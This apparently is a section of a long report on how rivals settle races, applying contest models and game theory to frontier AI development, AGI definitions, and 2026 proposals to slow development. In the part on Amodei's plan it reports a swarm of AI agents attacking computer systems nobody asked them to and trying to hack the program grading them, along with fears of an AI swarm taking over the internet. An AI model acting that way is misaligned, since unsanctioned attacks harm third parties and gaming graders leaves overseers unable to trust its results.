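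Doubt about who will win is a poor predictor of whether rivals will settle, because it was present in most of the failures as well as most of the agreements. Doubt can give a rival reason to settle if it fears losing, or to wait if it still hopes to win. Sony gave way in 1995 when IBM's threat made defeat look likely, while both railroad companies held out as long as each expected to get more than half of the route.

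Rising costs came before several agreements, but they are hard to separate from pressure by outsiders. The railroad companies ran short of money just as Congress lost patience, and Celera's shares had fallen before the White House pushed for a truce. The cruiser talks are a better test because no outsider was involved. They failed in 1927 and succeeded in 1930, after the depression had made shipbuilding harder to afford. But the delegates in 1930 also accepted a way of exchanging heavy cruisers for light ones, so cost was not the only change.

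Rivals do not seem to need an achievement that others can check to reach an agreement. The genome teams made a joint announcement when outsiders could check only one side's data. Being easy to check was also not enough to produce an agreement in the Moon race, where a landing would have been easy to verify but the rivals did not agree to share it. Checking matters more for whether an agreement lasts, as the French and American governments found when geneticists compared the HIV samples.

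None of the five conditions explains why the element laboratories cooperated with the second panel when the first panel had never met. The scientific unions had about as much leverage in 1985 as in 1974, but they changed the panel's membership and procedure. A badly designed process can fail even when the conditions for agreement are fairly good.

These fourteen attempts come from seven rivalries, so they are not all independent. They also exclude rivals who never held talks. Such rivals leave few records, and there may be many of them, so agreement is probably rarer than the table suggests.

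## How a negotiated milestone changes the incentive to race

Rivals who reach an agreement may still race as hard as before. A simple economic model shows which terms of an agreement weaken the incentive to race and which strengthen it. Economists have recently extended such models to AI, where one developer's haste could endanger all developers.

### A contest between two rivals

Suppose two equally capable rivals each decide how much effort to put into winning. Effort can mean money, overtime, or taking risks such as skipping tests. If their efforts are x₁ and x₂, the first rival wins with probability x₁^r/(x₁^r + x₂^r). When r is 0, each has an even chance regardless of effort, and the higher r is, the more an advantage in effort counts. The winner gets W and the loser gets L, so the prize spread is W − L.

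Each rival adds effort as long as one more unit raises its expected reward by more than one unit. When both exert the same effort x, a little more effort raises a rival's chance of winning at the rate r/(4x), so its expected reward rises at the rate r(W − L)/(4x). This rate equals one when x = r(W − L)/4. Each rival exerts that much effort in equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing its own effort alone. The formula holds for r up to 2.

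With r = 1 and total rewards of 100, the model gives these results:

| Winner's and loser's rewards | Prize spread | Each rival spends | Each rival's average reward after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 0 | 100 | 25 | 25 |
| 80 and 20 | 60 | 15 | 35 |
| 60 and 40 | 20 | 5 | 45 |
| 50 and 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 |

In the 100–0 race, the rivals spend 50 between them, yet each still has an even chance of winning, as it would if neither had tried to get ahead. A 60–40 split cuts each rival's spending from 25 to 5 and leaves both better off on average. The model leaves out the work a project would need even without a rival, so the zero in the last row means only that there is no extra effort.

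The split has this effect only if the rivals expect it while they are deciding how hard to work. Suppose each has already put 25 units of effort into a 100–0 race when they agree to divide the rewards 60–40. The agreement moves 40 from the winner to the loser but saves none of the effort. The governments that settled the AIDS patent dispute in 1987 were in this position because their scientists had already developed the test. If the rivals instead see an even chance of a 60–40 settlement from the start, the spread they expect is 60, halfway between 100 and 20, and each puts in 15.

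A milestone can also increase effort. If backers offer an extra 20 to whoever reaches the halfway point first, each rival spends another 5, for a total of 30. If the backers instead move 40 of the final prize of 100 to the halfway point, each rival spends 10 on the first half and 15 on the second. Each rival's total is still 25, but they start hurrying sooner, and they would spend more if winning the first half also gave the winner a head start in the second. The public genome project's decision to aim for a draft by spring 2000 had a similar effect, because it gave the rivals a reason to race for an unfinished sequence.

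A clearer finish line can also make rivals race harder, because it raises r. When people disagree about what counts as winning, extra effort has less effect on who is judged to have won. Suppose the winner gets 100 and the loser gets 0. If r is 0.5 in a disputed race and an agreed criterion raises it to 1, each rival's spending doubles from 12.5 to 25. Rivals who agree on a definition of success without also agreeing to divide the rewards could therefore make their race worse.

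Dividing the rewards also has a drawback, because a rival that did nothing in the 60–40 race would still collect 40, only 5 less than it could expect from competing. To prevent this, the agreement would have to reserve the second prize for a rival that finishes and meets an agreed standard. A journal's grace period for scooped papers works this way, because the scooped team still has to complete its paper.

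### Haste and quality in structural biology

In the protein races that Hill and Stein studied, losing papers received 44 percent of a pair's citations, while scientists expected them to receive about 29 percent. If citations were the only prize and r were 1, each team would spend about 3 percent of the prize's value on racing at the measured split and about 10.5 percent at the expected one. On these assumptions, scientists who overestimate the penalty for losing by this much race more than three times as hard as the true penalty would justify.

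However, the losses extend beyond the scooped paper. Scooped scientists also received 20 percent fewer citations to their later work, and novices received 34 percent fewer. Five years later, scooped scientists were about 6 percent less likely to be adding structures to the Protein Data Bank. The way citations are split between the two laboratories also depends on reputation. A well-known laboratory received 65 percent of the pair's citations when it beat a little-known one, but the little-known laboratory received only 46 percent when it won.

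Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, modeled why competition leads scientists to rush. They assumed that a scientist who spends longer on a structure produces a better one but is more likely to see someone else publish first. In their model, scientists finish sooner when the winner takes a larger share of the credit, when rivals tend to start at about the same time, and when a rival is more likely to exist.

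To test this, they estimated how many citations each of about 16,000 structures was likely to attract, using only facts known beforehand, such as the type of protein and the number of earlier papers about it. Structures ranked near the top by this estimate were about 60 percent more likely to be in a race than those near the bottom. Scientists finished those near the top about two and a half months faster, and the structures' quality was 0.7 standard deviations lower on an index of three technical measures.

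Adjusting for the size and complexity of the molecule reduced the quality gap by only about 10 percent, so the difficulty of important proteins seems to explain little of it. Hill and Stein also looked at publicly funded groups whose mission was to solve a wide variety of structures. These groups published papers on only 19 percent of their structures, compared with 83 percent for other scientists. They took slightly longer over promising structures, and the quality of their work fell less steeply as a structure's promise rose. They were still more than a year faster on average than other scientists, partly because they rarely stopped to write a paper, so scientists can finish quickly without a race.

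In a separate survey experiment covering several sciences, researchers who were led to think a project was very competitive chose to work faster and do fewer quality checks. This supports the link between competition and haste, but none of these studies tested how scientists behave when credit is shared differently.

Later teams made up most of the lost quality, but improving a structure usually took a new experiment. Hill and Stein estimate that these improvements have cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971.

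### A danger shared by both sides

Biologists can redo a structure that a competitor rushed, but AI developers might not get a second chance if a competitor lost control of a very powerful system. In 2016 Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published *Racing to the Precipice*, an early model of this problem in which developers may sacrifice safety to finish first. Each developer in that model makes a single decision that it cannot change, so none can respond to what a rival does, as Fudenberg and Koh point out in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026).

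*Against racing to AGI* illustrates the case for racing with a one-off choice faced by two countries. Each gets a payoff of 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each country does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced than if both did. The paper then disputes that these are the real payoffs.

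In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two companies can change speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, slower than a company's AI can advance at full speed. Whenever the leading company's AI is ahead of safety knowledge, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Until a disaster happens, a company's profits rise with its own progress and fall with its rival's. "Racing" means going at full speed, and "pacing" means the leader slows down so that safety knowledge and its rival can catch up.

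The outcome depends on how dangerous racing is:

- **Low risk:** Both companies earn more by racing, so an agreement to pace would not last.
- **Intermediate risk:** Either pattern can sustain itself. Each company is willing to pace if it expects the other to pace, and races if it expects the other to race regardless.
- **High risk:** Permanent racing is no longer stable, because a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival keeps racing.

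The intermediate range runs from (1 − g)(α − β) to (1 − g)α. Here g is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of a company's top speed, α is the rate at which a company's own progress raises its profits, and β is the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, g is 0.5, α is 2 and β is 1, so the range runs from 0.5 to 1.0, and they set the risk at 0.9. A company with a small lead then earns 0.345 for each unit of its current profits by racing on, and 0.340 by slowing down while its rival catches up and keeps racing. If both companies started level and paced, each would earn 0.40 under Fudenberg and Koh's formula.

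An agreement would be most useful in this intermediate range of risk. It could move both companies from racing to pacing without penalties, by giving each a reason to expect the other to slow down. At low risk, an agreement would need penalties. The public might still want one, because the companies in the model count only their own lost profits.

Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain. Suppose companies keep new models hidden for a year and safety knowledge advances at half of top speed. A company that secretly raced would gain a lead worth six months of full-speed work before its rival found out. At intermediate risk, pacing can therefore last only if the delay before discovery is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside companies, such as staff of the nonprofit METR, could shorten it.

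*Racing to Ruin* (2026), by the same two economists, reaches a similar conclusion for companies that cannot start again once they stop. When monitoring is very unreliable, a company may learn that its rival has stopped too late for a response to be worthwhile, and both may race until disaster strikes. When the companies have little trust in each other's rationality, they always race until disaster strikes.

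There is some evidence that people respond to each other in this way. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Domingos and Han in which two players repeatedly chose between safe development and faster, unsafe development. The planned comparison, between two fairly high levels of risk, found no clear difference. An exploratory analysis found that players' unsafe choices were related to what their rival had just done and to whether they were ahead or behind. But only the winner could suffer a disaster, so the experiment did not test how people behave when they share the danger.

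### How much the contest speeds up AI development

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much faster three developers would go when competing than under a common rule. The model covers the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer uses 5 percent of its computing power for safety research and chooses how to divide the rest between making its AI more capable and serving customers.

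A catastrophe at any of the three developers destroys the value of all three. If there is no catastrophe, half of the industry's value goes to whichever developer becomes the commercial leader, and all three share the other half equally. Arriving early improves a developer's chance of becoming the leader. A developer that arrives a year before its two rivals, which arrive together, has a 55 percent chance, compared with a third if all three arrive at the same time.

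| Arrangement | Share of computing power spent on capability | Length of the period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Racing for a prize worth a quarter of the industry's value | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| Common rule that adds at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| No reward for arriving early | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

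Of the cases modeled, the second row most resembles an agreement to divide the prize. Halving the prize removes about a third of the risk, roughly as much as a rule that delays everyone by up to a year.

Gan explains the difference between 18 and 69 months by asking how much an extra month must reduce the hazard, meaning the total risk over time, before a developer will accept the delay. Under a common rule, the developers accept another month if it cuts the hazard by 0.25 percent, which compensates them for receiving their profits later. A racing developer requires a cut of 8.3 percent. Of the difference, 0.5 percentage points come from its counting only a third of the hazard it creates, since its rivals bear the rest. The other 7.5 points come from the contest for the prize.

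The contest's share of the extra risk depends on which of these two causes Gan removes first. Removing the contest first lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 12 percent, which closes 91 percent of the gap between racing and the common rule. If Gan first makes each developer count all the hazard it creates, the probability falls to 33 percent, and removing the contest closes only the remaining 39 percent of the gap. The order matters because a developer that counts only a third of the hazard gives three times as much weight to every gain from speed, including a better chance at the prize.

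| Contest's share of the extra risk | If racing carries a 75% risk | If racing carries a 25% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Contest removed first | 91% | 69% |
| Contest removed second | 39% | 20% |
| Average of the two orders | 65% | 44% |

An agreement that removed the contest could help a lot, but how much depends on how dangerous racing is. At the lower level of risk, the larger part of the problem, on average, is that developers ignore the danger they pose to their rivals, which dividing a prize would not fix.

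### Open publication, restraint and audits

In Gan's model, if all developers immediately published what they learned about making AI more capable, they would slow to the pace of the common rule even without a speed limit. Nobody could get ahead, so there would be no race. Each developer's research would also speed up everyone's progress, so a developer doing a third of the research would account for a third of the time saved and a third of the added hazard, and would weigh the two against each other as the whole industry would.

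This requires much more openness than Fudenberg and Koh's suggestion of outside evaluators, who would show how far a company had got but not how. Everyone would also have to take part, whereas the Bermuda rules covered only one side of the genome race. Gan notes that real publication falls short in other ways. A developer that publishes late keeps a head start, some research may stay private, and foreign rivals can use whatever is published.

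One developer limiting its own research lowers the risk much less than a common rule would. If one of the three cuts its capability research to 0.06 percent of its computing power, the other two reduce theirs only from 50 to 35 percent. The probability of catastrophe falls to 57 percent, and this drop is about a quarter of what the same limit would bring if it applied to all three.

Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026. The signatories agreed to safety audits but not to any restriction on their pace, so developers in the model race as fast as before. If the audits led every developer to devote 25 percent of its computing power to safety instead of 5, the probability of catastrophe would still fall from 75 to 54 percent. But the developers would also raise the share for capability research from 50 to 75 percent,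 leaving less computing power to serve customers. If they devoted the same share to safety under a common rule on speed, the probability would fall to 4 percent. Gan does not estimate how well the accord's audits would work.

### Where Gan's results break down

The 18 months and 75 percent risk for racing developers are inputs to the model, not predictions. Gan took them from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then set the strength of the contest so that developers would choose to spend half of their computing power on capability research. The 69 months is a result of the model, but it depends on these inputs.

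It also depends on Gan's assumption that delay makes AI safer, because safety knowledge builds up month by month and makes every later model less dangerous. If that were not so, slowing down would only expose people to dangerous systems for longer, and even a common rule would not slow development.

The method fails if developers at full speed would get through the period in less than about 13 months, because no strength of contest then makes 50 percent a stable choice. When Gan keeps the original strength and shortens the period to 9 or 12 months, developers race at the maximum of 95 percent.

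It also fails if the full-speed risk is below about 12 percent. Developers would then spend more than half of their computing power on capability research even without a contest, because they want their profits sooner and ignore the danger to their rivals. As the risk falls toward that level, the contest's share of the gap shrinks to zero, at least when Gan removes the contest first. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates of the risk were only 5 to 10 percent. But those estimates did not assume a full-speed race, so they should be lower than the full-speed risk used in the model.

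The common rule maximizes the developers' combined profits, but it may not be best for everyone else. The model leaves out both what customers would lose by waiting an extra four years for better AI and the harm a catastrophe would do to anyone but the developers.

Gan disagrees with Fudenberg and Koh about whether a voluntary promise to slow down could hold. In Gan's model it could not, because each developer would gain by breaking it. But Gan's developers each choose one research share for the whole period, so none can speed up in response to a rival that cheats. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies can respond this way, and at intermediate risk the prospect of that response keeps both from speeding up, provided each would find out soon enough if the other cheated.

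## What would count as winning in artificial intelligence

The developers in Gan's model know where their race ends, but real frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models of their time, are racing without an agreed finish line. Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) suggests that the boom in generative AI might have come later without the rivalry between those two companies.

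### Four candidate finish lines

People most often name artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the finish line. A group of researchers settled on the term in 2002, after Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested it for a book title. They learned afterwards that the physicist Mark Gubrud had used it in 1997, according to Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), an article on a Chinese business and technology site.

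Another candidate is AI that can improve itself. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses "recursive AI" for a system that could carry out all of AI research and produce much better systems without human help. A developer that had one might keep extending its lead. Hendrycks and colleagues note that strategically important kinds of AI can arrive before or after AGI, so one developer could be first to build recursive AI and another first to build AGI.

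Governments also talk about market share and military power. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, has defined winning as 80 percent of the world using American AI technology. In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Kahl and Mitre count five races between the United States and China, including races to use AI in the armed forces and throughout the economy. They think the United States narrowly leads the race to AGI but has fallen behind in manufacturing, where China installs the most industrial robots.

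### One system, several verdicts

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released a model called GPT-6 Astra. The company's president, Greg Brockman, ended a press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era" (Siegler 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society 2026) found that neither man gave a definition or a test, and that no test of AGI is generally accepted.

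The year before, Hendrycks and colleagues had proposed defining AGI as AI that can match or exceed the range and skill of a well-educated adult's thinking. Their test gives equal weight to ten areas of ability, such as reasoning, working memory and visual processing, taken from a standard theory of human intelligence. A score of 100 percent means AGI. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27 percent, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57 percent. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories.

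*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits Hendrycks and colleagues with fixing the ten areas in advance, so that a system cannot pass by doing well in only its best ones. The panel that judged claims to new elements also set its criteria before its verdicts. But the choice of weights still matters, and because the score is an ordinary average, strength in one area can make up for weakness in another. Multiplying the ten scores and taking the tenth root, another common way of averaging, would have given GPT-5 a score of zero. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) asks whether a system that cannot retain anything new is generally intelligent at all, however well it scores elsewhere. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a single total can mislead and recommend reporting all ten scores.

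The main definitions give different answers for Astra:

| Definition | What it requires | Evidence on GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Outperforming people at most economically valuable work | Unclear: 72.6% on a test of computer use, 41.4% on AutomationBench |
| François Chollet, AI researcher | Learning new skills efficiently | Strong: up to 99.9% on a test of unfamiliar environments |
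| Hendrycks and colleagues | Full marks in ten areas of human ability | Probably not met: it does not carry what it learns from one task to the next |
| Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, AI researchers | Broad abilities beyond those a system was trained for | Met, as it was by the chatbots of 2023 |

Even a single test can give very different results depending on how it is run. ARC-AGI-3 puts a system in an unfamiliar environment where it must work out the goal without written instructions. Astra scored 62.7 percent in the standard setup, where a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep, and 99.9 percent when the testers also preserved its reasoning between steps. ARC Prize, which runs the test, warns that even a perfect score would not prove a system is AGI. Results also depend on how reliable the system has to be. Huxiu reports that Astra could work alone for 12 hours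 if it had to succeed half the time, but for only 70 minutes if it had to succeed 80 percent of the time.

People who define AGI differently could go on disagreeing about whether any system qualifies, as Agüera y Arcas and other researchers already do about the chatbots of 2023. Musser notes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that AI reached AGI years ago by some older definitions and still lacks essential abilities by others. Huxiu's article therefore seems wrong to argue that people would stop disagreeing once a system had really reached AGI, and that the disagreement itself shows none has.

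### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project shared OpenAI's values, took safety seriously and came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. OpenAI made the promise because it was worried about a late race to AGI "without time for adequate safety precautions".

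If a developer cared only about AGI going well, and its rivals were equally careful, this promise would remove the prize spread. OpenAI wrote that it would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others to succeed. But OpenAI alone judges whether a project is safe enough or close enough to AGI, since the charter gives no rival, court or panel the power to decide. The charter also leaves the terms of any assistance to later agreements, and no other developer had to promise anything in return.

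OpenAI's finances have also changed since 2018. In October 2025 it reorganised its business as a company with outside shareholders, who could lose a great deal if OpenAI gave up the race. Microsoft's stake was worth about $135 billion. In an agreement with the California Attorney General (2025), who supervises charities in the state, OpenAI said the new company would publish the charter, which it described as the principles the company would use. The agreement did not add a test for when the promise applies.

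OpenAI left the promise out of a new statement of principles in April 2026. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, concluded that OpenAI would no longer step aside. This slightly overstates the change, because the charter was still on the company's website in August. The new principles mention working with other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems before going further, but not helping a rival finish first.

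### When AGI was worth money

OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft was closer to a negotiated milestone, because two parties had accepted it and a great deal of money depended on it. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, follows its terms from 2019:

| Date | How the companies would know AGI had arrived | What depended on it |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | No public test | Microsoft's licence covered only technology from before AGI |
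| 2023 | OpenAI's systems could generate about $100 billion in profits, according to a later press report | Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology |
| October 2025 | OpenAI would declare it and an independent panel would verify it | Payments to Microsoft, its exclusive rights and its access to research methods |
| April 2026 | No test needed | Nothing: payments end in 2030 and Microsoft's licence in 2032 |

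OpenAI stood to gain from an early declaration, which would free it from sharing revenue with Microsoft, while Microsoft would benefit from a later one. The 2023 test used profit, which accountants could at least estimate, but profit is a poor measure of intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the iPhone has also earned billions.

The panel of 2025 was meant to deal with this conflict. Under the terms published by OpenAI (2025), Microsoft's exclusive rights would last until AGI, and the revenue payments would continue until the panel verified it. Microsoft would also lose access to OpenAI's confidential research methods when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. But the companies did not publish the panel's members or criteria. The agreement also let Microsoft pursue AGI by itself, but if it used OpenAI's technology to do so before AGI was declared, it had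 to keep its models below a limit on computing power. That limit was far above the amount used for the leading models of the time, so it did not require anyone to slow down.

The companies dropped the arrangement six months later without using the panel. According to OpenAI's *Next phase of Microsoft partnership*, the payments run through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. Both companies wanted to know when their obligations would end, and a date was easier to use for that than a definition.

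The old terms gave OpenAI a financial reason to reach AGI sooner, so this milestone may have increased the pressure to race. The new terms removed that reason and made talking about AGI less consequential. Under the 2025 terms, a formal declaration of AGI would have gone to the panel. When a reporter asked Brockman in September whether OpenAI was making such a declaration, he replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

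### The 2025 Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, has a much clearer finish line. Students attempt six problems worth seven points each, and in 2025 a gold medal required 35 points. Experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five problems that July, and both companies announced scores of 35.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind disagreed about who could award the points. OpenAI had three former medallists mark its model's proofs. Google DeepMind had the Olympiad's markers grade its proofs by the same standards as the students'. Thang Luong, who led Google DeepMind's effort, said that nobody could claim a medal without using the organisers' marking guide, which was not public. He added that losing one point would have meant silver instead of gold. OpenAI published its proofs, so other mathematicians could at least check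 them.

The companies also gave different accounts of when they were allowed to announce. OpenAI announced first, on 19 July, the day of the closing ceremony. Its researcher Noam Brown said an organiser had asked the company only to wait until the ceremony ended, and that it had done so. Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, said the Olympiad's board had asked all AI laboratories to wait until independent experts had checked the results and the students had received their applause. Google DeepMind announced on 21 July, with permission. Harmonic, another AI company, said the board had asked it and the other participants to wait until 28 July.

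Gregor Dolinar, the Olympiad's president, confirmed Google DeepMind's score but said the Olympiad could not verify how the companies had produced their proofs, including how much computing power they had used or whether people had helped. The Olympiad had a fixed threshold and experienced judges, but it had no power over a company that used its problems without entering its grading process.

### Two proofs at almost the same time

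Famous open problems in mathematics have even clearer finish lines. Mathematicians state the problem long before anyone solves it, and a program such as Lean can check every step of a proof written in its formal language.

On 26 October 2026 OpenAI released a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the time needed to solve a standard type of logic puzzle grows exponentially with the puzzle's size. Anthropic posted its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), and reported that one of its internal models had found the main algorithm on 16 October. Priority could depend on the date of discovery or the date of publication, as with Darwin and Wallace, but nobody had to argue about whether the hypothesis was false. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that other researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

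Four weeks later, on 23 November, the companies released proofs of VP ≠ VNP in the reverse order, Anthropic first and then OpenAI. The problem dates from the late 1970s and concerns which calculations can be done with a manageable number of additions and multiplications. Both proofs came with versions for Lean, as Scott Aaronson, another computer scientist, reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), so the companies did not need a referee to decide whether either proof was right.

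A clear finish line prevented one kind of dispute, but there is no sign that it slowed either company. In the contest model, a clearer line makes rivals race harder. Solving a problem also doesn't settle who is ahead in AI. Days after releasing Astra, OpenAI announced its work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the flow of fluids. The AGI Society pointed out that a stronger internal model had produced the proof. Astra had only helped to formalise and check it.

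### Announcing a discovery without publishing it

On 5 December 2026 the same two companies took a very different approach to a discovery. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), they announced that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first, and they did not name the affected algorithms or publish their methods. They said there was no immediate threat to the public.

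Like Collins and Venter in June 2000, Anthropic and OpenAI made a joint declaration in which neither claimed to have won. But the genome teams were preparing to publish, while the two companies were holding back results that would have earned them considerable scientific credit. Whichever company published first could also have helped criminals and spies, and would probably have taken much of the blame. Both therefore had a reason to wait that they did not have with the two proofs.

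Along with the announcement, both companies brought forward their own switch to newer encryption standards, which the weaknesses do not affect, to the first half of 2027. However, the announcement came after the discoveries, so it cannot have slowed the work that led to them. Secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to judge what each company found. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency had confirmed the discovery after a briefing from the United States, but most researchers have to rely on such assurances.

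### Whether an agreement could create a finish line

Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, argue that none of the usual candidates for a finish line would end the competition between the United States and China. A military lead would be temporary, because other countries copy new weapons. The only way to win permanently would be to conquer or permanently disable the other side, which they consider a moral and geopolitical catastrophe. A commercial lead would not last either, because customers can easily switch to another model.

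They also think that speeding up can help a rival. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasoned at length before answering. OpenAI revealed little about how it worked, but the release showed competitors that the approach was worth pursuing. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later.

Self-improving AI is the hardest case for this argument. Arbel and Tokson accept that it could produce a lasting lead if it improved itself fast enough. They doubt that it would, because returns to research usually diminish and a developer would still need chips and electricity. But if they are wrong, the first developer to automate its research could win, and rivals who think this is possible have a reason to hurry now.

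Their argument also applies better to countries than to companies. A lead of a few months may not change the balance of power, but it can bring a company customers and investors, as Celera's temporary lead did. Arbel and Tokson recognise that believing in a race can help create one, because each side treats the other's spending as a threat.

If AI has no natural finish line, developers or governments could still create one by agreement, as the two railroad companies did in 1869. AGI would be a poor choice, given how much people disagree about Astra. Narrower thresholds might work better. Hendrycks and colleagues also define AI that can design a pandemic pathogen and AI that can carry out sophisticated cyberattacks on power grids or banks. Evaluators could test for parts of these abilities without deciding whether a system is generally intelligent.

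Rewarding the first developer to reach a new milestone could make the race worse. A milestone would be more likely to slow developers down if each had to stop there until it had shown that its safeguards worked. OpenAI's leaders proposed limits of this kind in November 2026 and suggested perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, as a possible way to define them.

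## Limits proposed by frontier AI developers in 2026

Between July and December 2026, employees and executives of frontier developers published several proposals for slowing AI development, and the White House persuaded six companies to sign a voluntary safety agreement. Some of the proposals would set a ceiling at which a developer would have to stop or wait.

| Proposal | What it would measure | What would follow | Who would check | Who is bound |
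|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' statement, July | Nothing yet | Work on tools for slowing down | Nobody yet | Nobody |
| Amodei's plan, September | Safety practices, later the rate of progress | More time for safety work | Evaluators inside each company | Anthropic, for the first step |
| White House Accord, 29 September | Safety controls, not speed | Audits and internal safety teams | Outside auditors | Six companies, voluntarily |
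| Pachocki's limits, 22 November | Perplexity and other measurements | A stop until monitoring of AI improves | Not stated | Nobody |
| Amodei's outline for a law, 30 November | Whether a new model is much stronger | A wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days | Evaluators and government | Nobody until it becomes law |
| Altman and Brockman's limits, 30 November | Ability relative to people | Proof of safeguards before each step up | Not stated | Nobody |

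### From an open letter to a plan

The employees' statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), received 1,386 signatures. It warned that AI companies might be close to automating their own research, and that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for slowing down, but did not propose a limit. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, added that he would like developers to start designing these tools before the government got involved.

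Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had signed the statement and went further in September. His *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second is an incident that alarmed him, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading them. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

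Amodei did not want to halt training. He wanted companies to take enough time to make each model safe, with outsiders confirming that they had. He thought that even an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
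3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first step. Amodei wrote that some kinds of coordination between companies would be legally difficult without government support.

### The White House Accord and outside evaluators

Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), they pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that the companies have until 31 December to form internal safety teams and hire the auditors. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The Accord does not limit how fast the companies may develop AI.

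In October, Anthropic began giving employee-like access to a team from METR, an evaluation nonprofit. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) describes the terms. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. METR publishes its findings, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require redactions in a few pre-agreed categories, such as customer data and details of how it builds its models, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks.

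Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised similar access in September. On 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company announced a scheme involving METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Many AI safety researchers thought it fell far short of the promise, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Transluce's part, for example, is a six-week pilot in which its staff will work on site and examine how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating by models, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors and thought the scheme plausibly satisfied the Accord, but not Altman's pledge.

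The difference matters for any limit on speed. An evaluator with access to most of a company's tools and staff might notice if the company secretly trained a forbidden model, but a team that spends six weeks reviewing one set of tests probably would not.

### A waiting period between models

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, outlines legislation with five elements: mandatory risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and broader powers to pace development. The speed limit would make a developer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The government could also block risky training.

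A fixed wait has more effect as development speeds up. If a company takes a year to build each new generation of models, a 90-day wait adds at most about a quarter to that time. If AI help cuts the year to three months, the same wait could double the time to six months. In practice the effect would be smaller, since people and older models could keep working during the wait. The rule also requires somebody to decide when a model is "much stronger" than the last one, though this is easier than deciding whether it is AGI.

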